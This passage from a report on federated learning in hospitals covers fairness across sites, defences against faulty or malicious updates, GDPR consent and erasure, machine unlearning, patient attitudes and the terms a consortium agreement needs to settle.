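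The federation can also change the training. Agnostic federated learning minimises the error at the worst-off site instead of the average error. In the earlier two-hospital example, the best value of a weight was 0.50 for A's patients and 0.90 for B's, and error grew four times as steeply at B.

| Method | Shared weight | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
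| Protecting the worst-off site | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

B gains far more than A loses, but A may not want to join a federation that makes its own predictions worse. The method also does nothing about errors in the records, because it treats a hospital with bad data like one with unusual patients and moves the model towards both.

Checking for bias can require sensitive details such as ethnicity. The amended AI Act allows providers and, in some circumstances, the organisations using a system to process such data for this purpose, provided that no other party gains access to them. Local checks in a federation fit this condition well, whereas a provider that collected the same details from twenty hospitals would find it much harder to meet.

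An outside inspector could fill some of the remaining gaps. According to the Act's preamble, providers may use certified services to verify their data practices. The hospitals could jointly hire one inspector to visit each site and report on the data without copying any. MELLODDY's members similarly hired a firm to audit their platform, though it audited security and not data.

### Faulty and malicious updates

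One careless or hostile site can damage a model that everyone uses. In the two-hospital example, the shared weight should be 0.60. If hospital B reported 20,000 patients by mistake instead of 2,000, its influence would rise and the shared weight would be 0.81. A hostile B could choose the result exactly. To make the shared weight 2.0, it would send 6.5, because

$$0.75 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 6.5 = 2.0$$

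The aggregator can replace the average with a statistic that is harder to distort, such as the median. If five equally large hospitals send 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 5.00, the average is 1.41 but the median is 0.52. But the median also ignores an honest hospital whose patients really are different. Limiting how far any site can move the weights is less drastic, but it slows training and still allows an attacker to do harm in small steps.

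Secure aggregation makes both defences harder because it hides individual updates from the aggregator, which then cannot take their median. Sites can prove cryptographically that their updates lie within a limit without revealing them, but this takes more computing. Without such proofs, the federation has to choose between hiding updates from the aggregator and letting it inspect them. Drug companies have good reason to hide theirs, but in a hospital federation with a trusted aggregator, inspection may protect patients more.

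The aggregator first has to verify who is sending the updates. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* that 87 of 89 published healthcare methods they had reviewed did not authenticate the participating computers. That matters little in a simulation, but in a real federation it would let an outsider pose as a hospital.

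The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against manipulated training data. Bürgler concludes that the provider remains responsible for the final model's quality regardless of how the sites trained it. A site that causes damage is therefore likely to answer to the provider under their contract, while the provider answers to the regulator.

### Why hospitals rarely rely on consent

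IMY chose a public-interest task rather than consent as the legal basis for the Swedish hospitals' use of medical records, and most of EXAM's ethics boards waived consent. To seek consent, hospitals would have to contact thousands of former patients, and those who reply may differ from those who do not, which would bias the model. The GDPR also requires patients to give consent freely, which is doubtful when they depend on the hospital for treatment.

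Patients can also withdraw consent at any time. According to Bürgler, the EDPB opposes switching to legitimate interests when consent is withdrawn or turns out to be invalid, because the controller has to settle the legal basis before collecting the data. A hospital that starts with consent may therefore have no other legal basis to use if that consent fails.

The EDPB's research guidelines would make consent somewhat easier to use. They accept broad consent to future projects within certain areas of research, and allow several controllers to rely on the same consent in certain cases. In its reply to the EDPB's consultation, CDM asked it to state that sharing a consent form does not in itself make bodies joint controllers.

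Hospitals that do not ask patients for consent still have to inform them. Under the GDPR, a hospital that collected the records itself must tell patients before using their data for a new purpose, and must explain their rights and name any recipients of the data. Research projects are exempt where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but only for data that a controller obtained from someone else. In a federation each hospital uses records it collected, so it generally cannot claim the exemption. Publishing a notice is easier than writing to every patient, but a website notice reaches few former patients.

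US law requires less. HIPAA does not require the four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance to ask patients before training on their de-identified records, and a patient might never learn that her records were used.

### Withdrawal once a record has shaped the weights

If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital must stop using her record for training and generally erase its research copy, but her withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful. If the hospital's legal basis is a public-interest task rather than consent, she cannot withdraw but can object. The rights to erasure and objection both have limits in research. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* notes that the guidelines cover when those limits apply, and the GDPR allows researchers to refuse erasure if it would seriously impair the research. The hospital keeps the record for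 her treatment in any case.

If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can easily leave her record out of later training rounds. It is harder to deal with the weights that already reflect her record, at least where they count as personal data. For some simple models, such as linear regression, the hospital can remove her contribution exactly. A linear regression depends only on sums over patients, so the hospital can subtract her part and recalculate the model.

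A neural network has no sums from which a patient's contribution could be subtracted. Her record affects her hospital's update in the first round, the aggregator mixes that update into the shared model, and every other hospital starts the second round from that model. To remove her influence completely, all the hospitals would have to repeat the training from the start without her record. For a federation like EXAM, that would mean 200 rounds at 20 sites to remove one patient out of 16,148.

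Machine unlearning research looks for ways to remove withdrawn records from a model with less computation than full retraining. One approach divides the records into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the predictions, so that a withdrawal affects only one model. With ten groups, retraining takes about a tenth of the computation, but each model learns from less data. Other methods need the training records or a stored history of every site's updates. Bürgler points out that no single party in a federation has the records, and that a stored history would be valuable to an attacker.

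Most unlearning methods for federated learning therefore remove the influence of a whole site's data. In one method, the departing hospital trains the model in reverse, raising its error on that hospital's patients while keeping it close to the average of the other hospitals' models. The remaining hospitals then train for a few more rounds to recover the lost accuracy. This is useful if a hospital leaves the federation but far too drastic for removing one patient's data.

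It is also hard to prove that unlearning worked. The hospital could run a membership inference attack to check whether it still detects the patient's record in the training data, but a failed attack is weak evidence, as the experiments on reconstruction showed. Unlearning can even expose her, because someone who has the model from before and after her removal can compare the two, and the differences point to the removed record.

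Differential privacy limits the problem of withdrawn consent in advance, because the model would be nearly the same without any one record. No data protection authority appears to have accepted this as equivalent to erasure. The most workable policy is probably to collect withdrawals and leave those patients' records out when the federation next retrains from scratch, on a date that the hospitals announce. Patients should know before training starts that withdrawal works this way.

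### What experts and patients think

Lieftink, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes*, interviewed 14 European experts on data protection and federated learning and held a panel discussion with five. The experts thought the main benefits of federated learning were that it shares and stores less personal data and reduces many of the risks of sharing. Their main worries were that it is harder to check data at the source and that little is known about how the technology could go wrong. The study is small, and people who work on federated learning are likely to favour the technology.

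In a separate comment, Brauneck and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the GDPR, because its ideas of transparency, fairness and error-free data fit machine learning poorly. This may explain why researchers who want to comply are still unsure how to do so.

Neither publication reports what patients think, but events in England give some indirect evidence. In 2021 the health service announced that it would collect family doctors' records in a national database, and more than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month. The government postponed the plan and promised that researchers would use the records only inside a secure environment. Many patients evidently object to a central copy, which is an argument for federated learning. But many may also have objected to outsiders, especially companies, using their records at all, and federated learning would not address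 that.

Federated learning gives patients less control than is claimed, because the hospital that keeps their records decides which projects to join. Patients have no more say than they would over a pooled database, and sometimes less. They can opt out under the European Health Data Space, but that right does not extend to a private federation of the same hospitals.

Control by the hospital still gives patients some protection. A hospital has a duty of confidentiality, can refuse projects its patients would probably dislike, and can leave a federation that misbehaves. But hospitals also have their own interests, such as keeping a valuable dataset from competing researchers. To give patients a say, a federation could put their representatives on the committee that approves projects, publish a list of the models it trains, and let people opt out at their own hospital. These measures need no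 new technology and would cost little compared with building the platform.

Smart meters could in principle give customers more control, because the device that trains the model is in their home and they could switch the training off. That advantage disappears if the supplier offers a cheaper tariff only to those who take part.

### What a consortium agreement must settle

Neither privacy law nor the AI Act determines who owns a jointly trained model, so the members have to decide by contract. DESCA, a template agreement that many EU-funded research projects adapt, is a useful starting point. The table compares its usual terms with what a federation would have to add.

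| Question | DESCA's usual answer | What a federation must add |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Partners that produce a result together own it jointly and may use it free of charge for non-commercial research | Whether every site owns the weights, and whether the aggregator does |
| Use outside the group | A joint owner may license the result to others after 45 days' notice and fair compensation | Who must attack the model before release, and what happens if it leaks |
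| A member's exit | A member that leaves on good terms keeps access to results produced until then | Whether its influence stays in the weights |
| Audit | Mostly left to the funder's rules on money and records | Who may inspect code, logs and data checks at each site |
| Liability | Excludes indirect losses and caps each member's liability in relation to its share of the costs | Who pays for a faulty update or a patient's claim |
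| Sharing of gains | "Fair" compensation, without a formula | How to value each site's data |

Joint ownership suits a research paper or a patent better than a set of weights. Every member helped produce every weight, so no member can identify its own part. Under DESCA's usual terms, any one of twenty hospitals could license the model to a company after giving notice, even if the others disliked the company. A federation that trains on patient records will probably want to require a vote on such licences. It may also have less freedom than the contract suggests, because the rules on genomes from NIH repositories limit who can receive some models.

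The terms for leaving are the hardest part of the contract to write. A departing hospital's records never left its site, but it cannot take back what the shared model learned from them. The contract can let the other members keep using the existing model, require them to remove the hospital's influence, or set a date after which they must retrain. Removing a whole site's influence is the most researched form of unlearning, so the second option is at least conceivable. Drug companies also have to consider secrecy, which is why MELLODDY's researchers suggested that companies leave only in groups.

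A cap on liability binds only the members and cannot reduce what a patient can claim under the GDPR, so a small hospital should ask for a promise that the member at fault will reimburse it. Secure aggregation can make it impossible to tell which member was at fault, which would leave that promise of little use. Members that want both secrecy and accountability could each keep signed copies of their own updates and disclose them only in a dispute.

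The drug companies share the gains by giving members use of the model or part ownership of it, without pricing each member's data. Hospitals rarely sell their models, so the question of how to share gains arises for them mainly when a company wants to turn the model into a product.

Pirmani and colleagues also discuss how the members update and eventually retire the model, which contracts easily overlook. Scanners, treatments and patients change, so a model that was accurate in 2026 may not be in 2030. If the federation has dissolved by then, a hospital still using the model has nobody to warn it if the model becomes less accurate.

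A contract also needs enforcing. According to Zhang and colleagues, MELLODDY and the platform behind the brain tumour study rely on organisational rules, which cannot stop a site's computer from training after its permission has lapsed. Zhang's team built software that checks the permission automatically:

1. Each institution proves its identity, and the system links it to details such as its ethics approval and the date the approval expires.
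2. Before each operation, the system compares those details with the rules of that particular study.
3. If the approval has expired or a detail is missing, the system refuses.
4. It signs a record of the decision cryptographically, so that an auditor can later detect changes.

The team installed the software at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, and found that it could enforce expiry dates and membership lists on their networks, across four legal systems. The team tested accuracy separately, in a simulated federation of blood counts from 35,315 people at 25 centres, and the results were comparable to those of pooled training. The five institutions have not yet reported a clinical model trained under these controls.
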